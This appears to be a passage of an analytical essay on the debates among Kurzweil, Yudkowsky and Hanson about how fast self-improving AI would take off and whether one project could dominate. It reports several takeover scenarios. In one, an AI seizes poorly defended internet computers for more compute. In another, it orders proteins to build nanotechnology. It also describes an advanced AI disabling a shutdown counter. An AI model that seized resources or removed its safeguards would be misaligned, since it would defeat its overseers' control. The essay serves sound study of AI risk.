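In a passage of his 2005 book headed "Runaway AI," Kurzweil argued that superintelligence would not immediately follow strong AI. He started with the opposing argument, similar to Good's intelligence explosion, that strong AIs would improve their own design in ever shorter cycles and so reach superintelligence almost at once. Kurzweil did not dispute the mechanism. "The logic of runaway AI is valid," he wrote, "but we still need to consider the timing."

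His reason was that human-level intelligence is not enough to improve intelligence. He asked readers to imagine telling a hundred reasonably well-educated people from a shopping mall to improve human intelligence. They would not get far, even with the design of human intelligence in front of them, and would probably struggle to build a simple computer. Faster thinking and better memories would not immediately solve the problem.

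A hundred scientists and engineers with the right training would do better, because they could improve a design they had access to. Kurzweil accepted that if a machine became equivalent to a hundred such people, then a thousand, then a million, all working much faster than humans, "a rapid acceleration of intelligence would ultimately follow."

He expected a machine to pass the Turing test, by conversing in text as convincingly as a human, around 2029. Such a machine would be closer to the shoppers than to the scientists, and would need time to acquire the remaining skills and knowledge. He therefore predicted an "era of consolidation" after 2029, in which machine intelligence would make rapid gains. The enormous expansion he called the Singularity would not come until the mid-2040s, which would leave people about fifteen years to merge with the machines.

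The comparison is a good reason to think that AI with average human abilities would not immediately set off an intelligence explosion. Even IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* makes the same point, using the example of a machine capable of general household work. If that machine could not do the work of an AI research laboratory, growth would continue as usual, because progress would still depend on how fast humans can think.

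But the comparison does not show that the delay would last fifteen years. Kurzweil appears to have reached 2045 largely by extrapolating the growth of computer hardware and guessing how much computation would transform society, according to AI Impacts' reconstruction of his reasoning, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He did not calculate how long a machine would take to go from a shopper's abilities to an engineer's.

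By Kurzweil's own account, machines might not take long to learn engineering. An ordinary person would need years of study to become an engineer, and the next person would have to start from the beginning. Kurzweil wrote in the same chapter that machines could read and combine all the knowledge on the web and share what they learned with one another. Once one machine had learned engineering, the others could have the skill almost immediately.

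### If machines match expert researchers first

Kurzweil assumed that machines would reach the level of an average person before that of a research scientist. If they develop in a different order, the shopping-mall argument gives no reason to expect a delay. An AI might be excellent at programming, mathematics and designing experiments while still lacking common sense in a kitchen. It would fail a demanding Turing test but could do the work of Kurzweil's hundred scientists. His argument then implies rapid acceleration, perhaps before he expected the consolidation to begin.

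Kurzweil has since abandoned the assumption. He wrote in 2024 that an AI would have to hide its abilities to pass the test, since instantly solving any math problem would give it away. He added that by the time AIs reach that level, they will "go far beyond the best humans in most fields." The post *New Book* reproduces a review that quotes an even stronger forecast, that by 2029 AI will be "better than all humans" in "every skill possessed by any human." Those skills include AI research, so the machine that passes the test in 2029 would be nothing like the people in the mall.

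According to a reader's notes on Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer*, posted under the same title, he listed AI's remaining weaknesses as contextual memory, common sense and social interaction, all of which most people do well. He also reportedly considered the ability to develop its own software the most important gap to close for reaching the Singularity. On this account, AI could gain the skill that matters most for a runaway takeoff before it can do everything a person can.

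The takeoff could still be slow for other reasons. For example, researchers might run short of computing power or have to wait for slow experiments, however capable their AI was. But Kurzweil's comparison of shoppers with scientists does not support these arguments.

### The dates of the merger

In 2024, Kurzweil repeated that people would "enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt." He expected them to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in abstract thought, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. The machine part of their minds would then have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and by 2045 their minds would have expanded millions of times over. He expected AI to become an extension of people instead of a competitor. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* quotes him as writing that "the AIs will become part of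 us," which is much the same conclusion More had drawn in 2000.

In 2005, Kurzweil expected full nanotechnology a few years before strong AI, and he counted on tiny robots in the brain to carry out much of the merger. But by 2024, he expected nanotechnology to mature after AI reached human level.

| | Kurzweil's forecast in 2005 | Kurzweil's forecast in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Full or mature nanotechnology | Around 2025 | During the 2030s |
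| AI passes the Turing test | Around 2029 | 2029, and probably sooner |
| Its ability at that point | Close to an average educated person | Far beyond the best humans in most fields |
| The Singularity | 2045 | 2045 |

Kurzweil now also expected AI to help build the connection. A Publishers Weekly review of *The Singularity Is Nearer* quotes his prediction that "aided by superhuman AI, we will engineer brain–computer interfaces." If so, people would have to trust a superhuman AI to help design their brain implants before they could merge with it, so merging could not be what made it trustworthy in the first place.

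Even a short wait could matter. Kurzweil estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months. At that rate, if the brain connections arrive five years after human-level AI, the same budget would by then buy about 13 times as much computing power for the stand-alone systems, not counting improvements in their software.

In a Science Friday interview about the book, Kurzweil kept his dates of 2029 for the Turing test and 2045 for the Singularity, though he said AI would probably pass the test sooner. If AI arrives early and the brain connections do not, people will spend longer alongside superhuman machines before merging with them.

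## Yudkowsky's case that self-improving AI would outrun any response

Yudkowsky agreed with Kurzweil and More that a ban on AI research would fail, but he did not think people would have time to merge with the machines or adapt to them. His book-length paper *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) proposed instead that researchers make sure the first powerful AI has good values. He wrote it for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that planned to build such an AI itself. He called an AI "Friendly" if it helps people and does not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. He ruled out safeguards that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since such safeguards would fail as the AI improved.

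### Why he opposed bans and regulation

Joy had written that "we" must give up dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky objected that humanity is not united enough to make such a decision. Opponents of cloning can succeed by keeping it rare, but opponents of AI would have to stop everyone from building it even once. As computers improved, AI would come within reach of countries that ignored a ban, then of smaller groups, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement." He suggested that anyone who thought the world could give up better computers too should try abolishing nuclear weapons first, since they have few civilian uses.

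He also thought delay would make AI more dangerous. With more computing power, people need less understanding to build an AI, but they need just as much to give it good values. A ban that slowed research without slowing chip production would therefore let less skilled people build AI, and would make the eventual takeoff faster. This is a good argument against such a ban, but not against one that also limits computing power.

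Yudkowsky objected to regulation because nobody could check whether developers were complying. An inspector can verify that designers have encoded a replicator's instructions as the Foresight guidelines recommend, but not that programmers were honest with themselves when they taught an AI its values. He compared a rule requiring such honesty to a law requiring modular code (code made of separate, self-contained parts). Programmers who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked modular. He expected lawmakers to choose strict-sounding rules that he thought would not work, such as unbreakable commands never to harm a human.

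Instead, he counted on the most advanced projects having the best researchers, who would also be the most likely to solve the problem of values. That is not very reassuring, because researchers can excel at making an AI more capable without being good at making it safe, or even interested in safety.

Yudkowsky preferred to choose which technology should come first and speed it up. This starts to help as soon as one group acts, whereas a ban does nothing until its supporters win enough political power. He wanted Friendly AI to come before nanotechnology, the reverse of the order Kurzweil expected in 2005. He argued that a safe AI would help people handle nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would help them handle AI.

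### Holding an AI back

An AI's ability to take off depends on its computing power and on how well it can rewrite its own code. Neither depends on how well its programmers have taught it good values, so it might be ready to take off before they finish. In that case, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to wait while they caught up, which he called a "controlled ascent."

For a simple AI, Yudkowsky proposed a counter that tracks how many improvements the AI has made to itself without human review. Suppose the AI normally makes 1,000 improvements a day. If the count reaches 50,000, the AI stops improving itself and alerts the programmers. If the count reaches 51,000 anyway, the AI shuts down. The software has to check the count after every improvement, because an AI on a fast computer might improve itself a great deal in an hour.

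The counter measures only the number of improvements, so it can miss a few very large ones. A more advanced AI might also notice the counter and remove it, thinking it was a mistake in the code. After that, the AI would wait only if it agreed that it should. Yudkowsky called the counter "only a makeshift safeguard" and wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during a controlled ascent.

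Rival projects limit how long anyone can wait. A project with a six-month lead that waits for a year will probably lose to one that doesn't wait at all. Yudkowsky therefore wanted any wait to be short compared with the gaps between projects. The time available then depends on the size of the lead, not on how long people need to respond. A six-month wait, for example, wouldn't help legislators who need two years to pass a law.

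Yudkowsky thought a careful project could keep its lead because he predicted, from his own untried theory, that the work on values would take less than a tenth as much programming as the rest of the AI. He wrote that this prediction would be wrong if developers had enough computing power to evolve AIs by trial and error, because teaching the AIs good values would then become the main part of the work. In that case, he wrote, humanity might survive competition among ten leading projects, "but not a hundred."

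### The dispute over Kurzweil's curves

In June 2002, Yudkowsky questioned Kurzweil about the speed of the transition during an online event, transcribed as *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002). Kurzweil predicted strong AI by 2029 but did not expect technology to "tear the fabric of human understanding" until around the mid-2040s. Yudkowsky asked from the audience how both could be true, giving the later date as 2040. Kurzweil replied that the first machine to pass the Turing test would not transform history immediately. Many more such machines would be needed, and they would have to develop into true superintelligences and combine with nanotechnology, which would "take a bit longer."

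A few days later, Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, called this gap between the dates bizarre. He felt the same about an answer Kurzweil had given him at a Foresight gathering. Yudkowsky had asked why AIs that think a million times as fast as people wouldn't speed up technology, and he remembered Kurzweil answering, "Well, that's another reason to expect Moore's Law to remain on course." Moore's Law is the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years.

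Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil treated superhuman AI as a product of technological progress but not as something that would change the pace of that progress. On Kurzweil's timeline, $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain, and a decade later it buys the power of a thousand brains. Computing power per dollar keeps growing on the same curve, even though superhuman machines could by then be doing the research.

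Kurzweil gave a reason for the delay between the two dates, so they are not really incoherent, and he later developed that reason with his comparison of shoppers and scientists. The remark about Moore's Law is more damaging, although it comes from an opponent's memory. The transcript supports Yudkowsky's reading, since in it Kurzweil calls strong AI "merely" the means by which technology will keep growing exponentially. Kurzweil could still be right if chips became harder to improve just as AI became better at improving them, but he would need to explain why the two effects should balance.

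### Why self-improvement would change the pace

In June 2008, Yudkowsky published *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, a post on a blog he shared with Hanson, explaining why he expected AI to break the trend. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the post along with their debate from later in 2008. "Foom" was their nickname for a very fast takeoff driven by recursive self-improvement, in which each better AI helps design the next.

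Yudkowsky began with what he called optimization, finding one of the few arrangements that meet a goal among the vast number that don't. Shuffling the parts of a car at random will almost never produce something you can drive. Engineers find a working arrangement by thinking, while evolution produces working animals through variation and natural selection. The rarer the arrangements a process can find, the more optimization power it has.

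He then distinguished between what a process produces, which he called the object level, and the process itself, which he called the meta level. In evolution, cats and butterflies belong to the object level, while mutation and selection belong to the meta level. A better cat does not make evolution work better. Very occasionally, though, something that evolved has improved evolution itself, and evolution has gone faster afterward. Sexual reproduction did this by mixing the genes of two parents.

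Science speeds up because people use each discovery to make others, but the basic design of the brain they use hasn't changed since before farming. Yudkowsky called the brain "protected" because no human invention rewrites it. Writing and the scientific method help people think, but he considered their effect shallow compared with the brain's own contribution. As a test, he suggested telling chimpanzees to check their ideas by experiment and seeing how far they get.

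An AI that could rewrite itself would have no protected level of this kind. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post from December 2008, Yudkowsky imagined giving an AI a seemingly ordinary programming job, writing a better method for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI used the old method in its own thinking, it could install the new one and start its next job with a better memory. That job might be to find a better way of learning.

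Yudkowsky's argument is sound up to this point. An AI that can rewrite its own methods of thinking has a feedback loop that evolution and human science have mostly lacked, so their past rates of progress are a poor guide to how fast such an AI would improve. But he does not show that the feedback would be strong. Hanson objected that being able to change yourself doesn't give you the wisdom to do it well, and Yudkowsky himself called his comparison with the history of life "mere analogic reasoning."

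### Flat or explosive

Yudkowsky thought an AI improving itself would either make almost no progress or improve explosively, with little chance of anything in between. He illustrated the effect of feedback with a bond that pays $10 a year. If you spend the interest, you have received $30 after three years. If you use it to buy more bonds, your income grows in proportion to what you already own. The first case follows *y* = *mt*, and the second follows *dy*/*dt* = *my*, which gives exponential growth. An AI that uses its improvements to find more improvements is like the investor who buys more bonds.

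Such an AI might also get stuck. A compiler that speeds up other programs can also speed up itself, but only once, by perhaps 50 percent. Eurisko, an early AI program that could revise its own rules of thumb, made some useful revisions and then stopped improving. Yudkowsky expected an AI below a certain level of ability to stall like this, and one above it to take off. Progress would continue at a pace people could follow only if each improvement made the next one harder by just the right amount, a condition he called an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole."

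In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky compared the threshold to one in the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The number *k* is how many further splits each split causes on average. If *k* is 0.9994, the reaction dies away, but at 1.0006 it keeps growing. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach *k* = 1 between its fifty-sixth and fifty-seventh layers, so adding that one layer would turn a reaction that dies away into one that keeps growing. Yudkowsky suggested asking how many further improvements each improvement to an AI leads to.

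But the reactor illustrates a sharp threshold better than it illustrates a fast takeoff. With *k* at 1.0006, its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, and Fermi kept it running for twenty-eight minutes. The speed of growth depends on how far *k* is above 1 and how long each round takes. For an AI, a round would last from one improvement to the further improvements it makes possible. The table, which is not Yudkowsky's, shows how quickly the rate of improvement would double if *k* stayed the same.

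| *k* | Doubling time with one-day rounds | Doubling time with 90-day rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9994 | Never; progress stops after about 1,700 improvements | Never; progress stops after about 1,700 improvements |
| 1.0006 | 3.2 years | 285 years |
| 1.1 | 7 days | 1.8 years |
| 2 | 1 day | 90 days |

With one-day rounds, the keyhole is narrow, because *k* must be between 1 and about 1.002 for the doubling time to be a year or longer. With 90-day rounds, *k* can be as high as 1.19. So Yudkowsky's claim is plausible for software changes that an AI can write and test by itself in hours, but much less plausible if each improvement requires a long experiment or a new generation of chips.

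*k* would also change as the AI improved itself. It would rise if a more capable AI found improvements more easily, and fall as the AI used up the easy ones. Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact, pointing out that an AI must find a new improvement each time, whereas uranium atoms keep splitting in the same way.

An AI might also cross the threshold by acquiring more computers. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes it already has in mind. It then takes over poorly defended machines on the internet, or rents more. Even if ten thousand times as much computing power made it only ten times as fast, those fifty years of work would take five, and each improvement would shorten the rest. This argument doesn't depend on the reactor analogy, since it requires only that the hardware already exists and that the AI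 can use it.

Yudkowsky drew his evidence against steeply diminishing returns from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it, and human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. This suggests that better brains did not become drastically harder to find on the way to human intelligence. It doesn't show what happens beyond that level, or whether the same would hold for engineers. Yudkowsky conceded that deliberate design might run into diminishing returns where evolution had not.

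Yudkowsky expected the takeoff to happen in "weeks or hours rather than years or decades," but he did not derive this from his equations. He thought real progress would be too irregular to predict mathematically, and wrote that he would "stick to qualitative predictions." His estimate of the takeoff's speed is the claim that matters most to anyone planning a response, but it is one of the least supported, resting mainly on his general sense of what a mind running at computer speed could do.

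In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky named two results that would count against his view. One was a self-modifying AI that climbed quickly to the level of a very intelligent human and then stopped. The other was an AI that programmers pushed smoothly up to human level and somewhat beyond without it ever gaining enough insight into its own workings to set off an intelligence explosion.

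### Local and majoritarian strategies

A fast takeoff would also limit who could respond. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies for reducing a risk according to how many people must cooperate. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money for the task. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group to act, such as most voters or most countries. A unanimous strategy fails if even a few people refuse.

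He thought a majoritarian strategy could work for people who had decades to build a movement, win over the public and defeat their opponents. A local strategy might need a hundred million dollars, which is hard to raise, but much easier than changing politics worldwide. Speeding up a good technology is usually local, slowing down a bad one is majoritarian, and stopping it altogether tends to require everyone.

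Most of the answers to Joy were majoritarian by this classification. Kurzweil relied on customers, institutions and the spread of good values through society, while Brown and Duguid relied on courts, governments and protest movements. For AI, a majoritarian strategy works if most developers build safe systems and those systems can contain the few dangerous ones. It fails if the first AI to cross some threshold becomes too powerful for anyone to correct a mistake in it. Yudkowsky called this a first-mover effect and thought it likely.

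To illustrate how quickly this might happen, Yudkowsky described an AI that thinks a million times as fast as a human and so could do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. He imagined it designing proteins, ordering them from commercial laboratories and using them to build its first nanotechnology, after which it would no longer have to wait for people to make things for it. He acknowledged that this was a story about what might be possible, and it assumes that the AI could get the designs right with very little experimenting. But if something like it happened, the response lag would be longer than the whole takeoff.

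Yudkowsky also doubted that defenders would win the race in nanotechnology, where Kurzweil was most confident. He pointed out that people had guns centuries before they had bulletproof vests, and that countries still rely on the threat of retaliation because they have no shield against a nuclear explosion. These cases show that a defense can arrive very late, but Kurzweil had cited computer viruses, where it did not. Neither set of examples settles what would happen with nanotechnology.

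Yudkowsky recommended preparing for a sharp jump in AI's abilities, though he couldn't be sure one would come. If progress turned out to be slow, people could switch to a majoritarian strategy and would have lost little, whereas a plan that relied on slow progress would fail disastrously if progress was fast. This is a good reason to study how to make an AI safe, but a weaker reason to try to build the first one, because racing to be first may leave everyone else with less time.

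### Merger in a fast takeoff

Merger works only if human augmentation keeps up with stand-alone AI, and Yudkowsky made his most careful argument on this point. He considered the extreme case of scientists scanning a person's brain into a computer, neuron by neuron, and then upgrading it. The computer would have to imitate every biological detail that affects thought, so it would need far more computing power than the brain. To upgrade the copy safely, the scientists would also have to understand how the brain produces intelligence. With that much computing power and knowledge, he argued, someone could already have built an AI.

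The argument is persuasive for brain scanning but weaker for implants and drugs, which require much less. For these, Yudkowsky relied on his judgment that biology is hard to work with, regulators might refuse to approve human experiments, and small boosts would not make anyone smarter than the smartest people already alive. He said he wasn't strongly confident that AI would be easier than augmentation, and that he might change fields if someone found a safer route.

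The protected-level argument gives another reason to expect augmentation to fall behind. In his June 2008 post, Yudkowsky imagined a series of drugs that each add five IQ points. He found it plausible that the world economy would then double about every seven years, because the drugs would change the brain only slightly. An AI that redesigned its whole mind would not be limited in this way. He added in December that an explosion could not begin by spreading through human brains, because nobody would be able to modify them until an AI was already superintelligent.

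People must also be able to see and judge each step before the next one arrives. If growth is either flat or explosive, Kurzweil's market test would give them almost no useful information. Below the threshold, customers would see a product that had stopped improving, and above it, the AI would surpass them within weeks. They would never try a system slightly more intelligent than themselves. But this conclusion depends on the narrow keyhole, which Yudkowsky supported mostly with analogies. If each round of improvement takes months, people might have years to watch.

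Finally, no single system can be allowed to get far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky expected one to do so because an AI can install an improvement in itself at once, while its rivals have to discover or obtain it. His main precedent was the human species, which is closely related to chimpanzees but ended up with all the technology. This is also an analogy, and not a very close one, because chimpanzees could not copy the improvements in human brains, while a company can hire a rival's engineers or steal its software. Hanson's main objection was that innovations would spread this way, so no project would get very far ahead.

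### His turn toward a halt

Yudkowsky eventually supported something close to what he had rejected in 2001. In a March 2023 *Time* article, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the computing jobs that produce the most capable AI models. He wanted the moratorium to cover governments and armies, and countries to be willing to destroy a data center that broke the rules, even by airstrike.

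Yudkowsky still believed that superhuman AI would overpower any human response, but he had lost hope that researchers would learn how to give it good values before someone built it. He estimated that AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its current abilities, and that making a superhuman version safe could easily take half as long. A local strategy cannot work if no group will know how to build a safe AI in time.

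He made the same case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). They argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. They want an international agreement to stop this work and control the chips it requires.

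In 2001, Yudkowsky called such a plan practically impossible because anyone who refused to join could ruin it. The most advanced AI now depends on large data centers full of specialized chips, which inspectors can find much more easily than a programmer in a basement, so a group of powerful governments might be able to impose a halt on everyone else, at least for a while. But as training methods improve, smaller groups will be able to do the same work with fewer chips, so his 2023 proposal included a limit on computing power that would get stricter over the years.

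## Hanson's case for a gradual, economy-wide transition

Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and that some people should work on making it friendly, but he doubted that one project could leave the rest of the world behind. They first discussed the question in June 2008 on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, then argued it there in long posts and comments from November 12 until mid-December. Carl Shulman, who studied the risks of AI, and the economist James Miller wrote guest posts.

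In *Setting the Stage*, Hanson estimated a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly, without warning, go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky's estimate was more than 10 percent. Hanson accepted that even a small chance would justify some preparation. He mainly objected that people who overestimated the chance would neglect other futures he thought more likely.

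Hanson applied ideas that economists had long used to explain growth and innovation, and he thought anyone proposing new ones had to show that they worked. Yudkowsky expected the old ideas to fail once minds themselves changed, because economists had only studied economies run by human brains.

### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson opened by asking readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists reviewing a business plan. A company called UberTool has found a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to spend millions improving them. It will keep the main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed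 the growth rate of the world economy.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people think better, including when designing computer tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team understood the most powerful invention of the century earlier than almost anyone, and it used its own tools to build better ones. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without taking over anything.

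Hanson doubted that the plan would have worked even with a look at modern software. He thought most tools need a few big ideas and then "thousands of small insights," which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If he was right, a company that keeps its tools secret loses the help of most of the people who would improve them.

Yudkowsky agreed in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* that Engelbart would have failed, but for reasons that need not apply to AI. A word processor helps people type their ideas but doesn't help them come up with any. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is struggling with a typewriter, an expected 20 percent improvement would really be 2 percent. A small team also gets nearly all its progress from outside. If it creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, making its own staff 50 percent more productive speeds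 up the total by only half a percent. An AI that did its own research could escape both limits, because it would be improving the thinking itself and most of the work would happen inside the project.

Haggstrom, a statistician who leaned toward Yudkowsky, wondered in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013) whether this fully answered Hanson. An AI might do 90 percent of the research where a word processor does 2 percent, but the remaining 10 percent could still hold it back. The arithmetic partly supports him. Making 2 percent of a job instantaneous speeds up the whole job only 1.02 times. Making 90 percent instantaneous speeds it up ten times, a large advantage but hardly enough to take over the world in weeks. For that, the AI would also have to speed up the rest, such as running experiments and making chips. Engelbart's failure is therefore good evidence about tools that help with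 part of a job, but much weaker evidence about a machine that could learn to do all of it.

### What makes a leader's advantage large or small

In *Friendliness Factors*, Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor in any field gets ahead of the others. These are some of them:

| Conditions that widen the gap | Conditions that narrow it |
|---|---|
| Winning once makes it easier to win again | Competitors buy what they need from one another |
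| Quality depends on a few crucial design choices | Quality depends on many small choices |
| The first to seize a resource can defend it cheaply | Information leaks, so rivals can copy the leader |
| Competitors start with very unequal resources | Shared standards make copied ideas easier to use |

Hanson thought the gains from major transitions were spreading more evenly over the course of history. The first form of life on Earth to succeed left no trace of any rival, and humans pulled far ahead of other apes, who could not copy human language. Farming and industry spread more evenly because people could copy each other. He attributed about half of farming's spread to farmers taking over land and half to their neighbors copying and interbreeding with them.

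This is only modest comfort. Hanson acknowledged that after the Industrial Revolution, northern Europe came much closer to taking over the world than any single city did. Ideas spread to other regions, but too slowly to protect many of the people Europeans colonized.

Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added more. He put most weight on how quickly a competitor can turn what it produces into a greater ability to compete. From then on, he and Hanson disagreed about which of these conditions would hold for AI, and examples from farming could not settle that.

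### From doublings in centuries to doublings in weeks

Hanson's broader reason for expecting the whole economy to change together was his study of long-run growth. He divided human history into three periods, each with a roughly constant doubling time for world output. According to the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, he found that growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and another 60-fold with industry. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in June 2008, he proposed that machine intelligence could bring the next jump.

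According to the article, growth slows as innovators use up the easy ideas and speeds up as a larger economy allows people to explore more ideas. In a passage that Econlib (2008) quotes, Hanson calculated that if the next transition resembled the last two, an economy that was doubling in about 15 years would soon double in a week to a month. The doubling times for hunting and farming below follow from his ratios.

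| Period | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 225,000 years |
| Farming | 900 years |
| Industry | 15 years |
| Next period, if the pattern holds | A week to a month |

Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 actually gives between three weeks and three months. Hanson also thought industry had not yet reached its full speed. Treder (2005), in *Next Big Thing*, quotes him as expecting its doubling time to fall to about six years. Starting from six years gives nine days to five weeks, which is close to the range he published.

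Haggstrom objected that two jumps are weak evidence for a third, and that Hanson offered little explanation of why the pattern should continue. Years before the debate, in a mailing-list post, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson had called a continuation of the pattern "a fantastic and radical prediction." During the debate, he put the probability that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

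Yudkowsky objected in *The Weak Inside View* that people with human brains had produced all the recent growth, and that Hanson was extending the trend past the point where this cause would change. Hanson had already argued in June, in *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*, that Yudkowsky's own theory fitted the record badly. If the biggest accelerations come from improvements to the process of invention, writing and science should have brought big jumps in growth, but the jumps Hanson found came with farming and industry. Yudkowsky replied in November that an ordinary invention can also have a huge effect by making many others possible. This defense is fair, but it makes his theory harder to test against history.

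Hanson's transition was gradual only compared with Yudkowsky's. He expected the shift to a new growth rate to begin with little warning and take a few years at most. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. At one doubling every 15 years, today's economy would take 180 years to grow that much.

### Emulations and the one-year lead

Hanson guessed that the first human-level machines would be emulations, computer models of particular people's brains. He expected these within about two to six decades, while most experienced AI researchers he knew of thought hand-coded AI was many decades away. His guess that emulations would come first has not held up, since AI systems were doing advanced research before anyone had emulated a human brain.

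In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson described how emulations might reach the market. Once a project with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try, because cheap artificial workers would be worth trillions. Most would fail, and the others would learn from their mistakes. When one group finally produced a sane, cooperative emulation, investors would pour money into its rivals. Hanson could not see how the leader would be much more than a year ahead.

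The leader would then have to make running its emulation cheaper than hiring a human worker, mostly through many small improvements. Winning over regulators and customers might take further months or years. A rival could overtake the leader at any of these stages. The winner might become extremely rich, and its country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but Hanson did not expect either to gain total control.

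Shulman saw a way around the need for outside help. The leading project could choose a few loyal experts and copy them until it had millions of workers with identical aims. No company or cartel has ever been so large and so united. He also thought that any American or Chinese president who understood this would nationalize the project. Hanson replied that companies would choose people for their skills, not their loyalty, and that even twins fight. He said Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants." Hanson's point about companies is reasonable, but governments often choose people for loyalty, and Hanson conceded that he could imagine how a rich Stalin might run such a project.

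A year's lead also matters far more once growth speeds up. If everyone's output doubles monthly, the leader has about 4,000 times the output of a rival that is a year behind. Hanson's scenario therefore depends on leads shrinking as growth accelerates. Leads might shrink because rivals' engineers would also work faster, but a lead based on a government secret or a legal monopoly might not shrink at all.

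Yudkowsky argued in *Total Nano Domination* that even a day could be enough. He wrote that computers had spread gradually because no group could improve them alone. A nanotechnology factory that could build its own parts and solar cells would not have to buy chips and electricity from others, as a software company does. If such factories already existed when one team produced working emulations that ran at 10,000 times human speed, an hour would give the emulations about a year to work on their own software. That would perhaps be enough to reach 100,000 times human speed, and the next hour would then give them more than ten years.

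On the same day, Hanson posted *Dreams of Autarky*, taken from an essay he had written in 1999. He argued that futurists routinely imagine groups that can supply all their own needs, because they underestimate how much modern production depends on the rest of the world. Hardly anyone wants to build a self-sufficient colony in Antarctica, though it would be easier than building one in space. Small isolated groups are becoming more capable, he wrote, but so are small groups that trade, and those remain far ahead.

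Yudkowsky then conceded that automation would probably increase gradually, and that a short lead would be worth little if computers were still so slow that the first emulations ran at a hundredth of human speed. Hanson conceded that a group could gain enormous wealth if it made the last breakthrough when computers were already far cheaper to use than human workers. So they partly agreed that a sudden local advantage depended on whether cheap, powerful hardware was available before the software.

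### Technology races that people expect to lose

Hanson also worried about what would happen if people believed Yudkowsky. In *Total Tech Wars*, he argued that any new technology can look like a war if people assume the winner will take everything. They will then refuse to share discoveries, suppress dissent and race to get ahead, and their rivals will have to do the same. He thought people were already too ready to think this way, and blamed it for a long history of wasteful government projects. He preferred companies to seek profits and depend on one another, since that gives them a reason to keep the peace.

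This warning also applies to More's advice that open societies should speed up to stay ahead of reckless or hostile developers. If those developers follow the same reasoning, the policy can produce a race that leaves everyone less time to build defenses.

Yudkowsky answered that the shape of the technology matters as well as people's expectations, and described three cases:

- If progress is smooth enough, nobody can pull far ahead even by keeping secrets.
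- If it is somewhat steep, a secretive project can dominate, but sharing will prevent this.
- If it includes a cliff, one more discovery can give someone the option of taking over, however much everyone has shared before.

Hanson's warning applies best to the middle case, where Yudkowsky placed nanotechnology. Yudkowsky placed AI in the last case, where sharing discoveries may still reduce the danger, but people cannot count on it to remove the danger entirely.

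Yudkowsky continued the argument in *Singletons Rule OK*. A "singleton," Bostrom's term, is a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, which could be a tyrant, a superintelligence or a democratic world government. Yudkowsky thought a good singleton might leave people free to run their own lives. Without one, he thought, powerful groups would waste vast resources fighting each other, and nobody could stop the worst abuses everywhere. Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose its character. But he feared the conflict that creating one might require, since others would regard it as an act of war to plan an AI that takes over the world.

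### Content, architecture and shared parts

For AI, the dispute over locality was about how easily one system could use another's improvements. Yudkowsky argued in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* that most improvements would stay where they were made. AI researchers in 2008 were building very different systems. A programmer starting a new one could download training examples but could not buy another system's learned concepts and plug them in. Even two copies of the same program, if they learned about apples separately, might store what they learned in incompatible forms.

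In *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson replied that most technologies start out in many incompatible forms and later settle on common standards. Academic researchers trying to publish papers had little reason to make their systems compatible, but companies selling products would have to. He also argued that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share improvements. Hanson admired Cyc, a long-running project to give computers a large store of common-sense knowledge, because he thought AI would need a huge amount of it.

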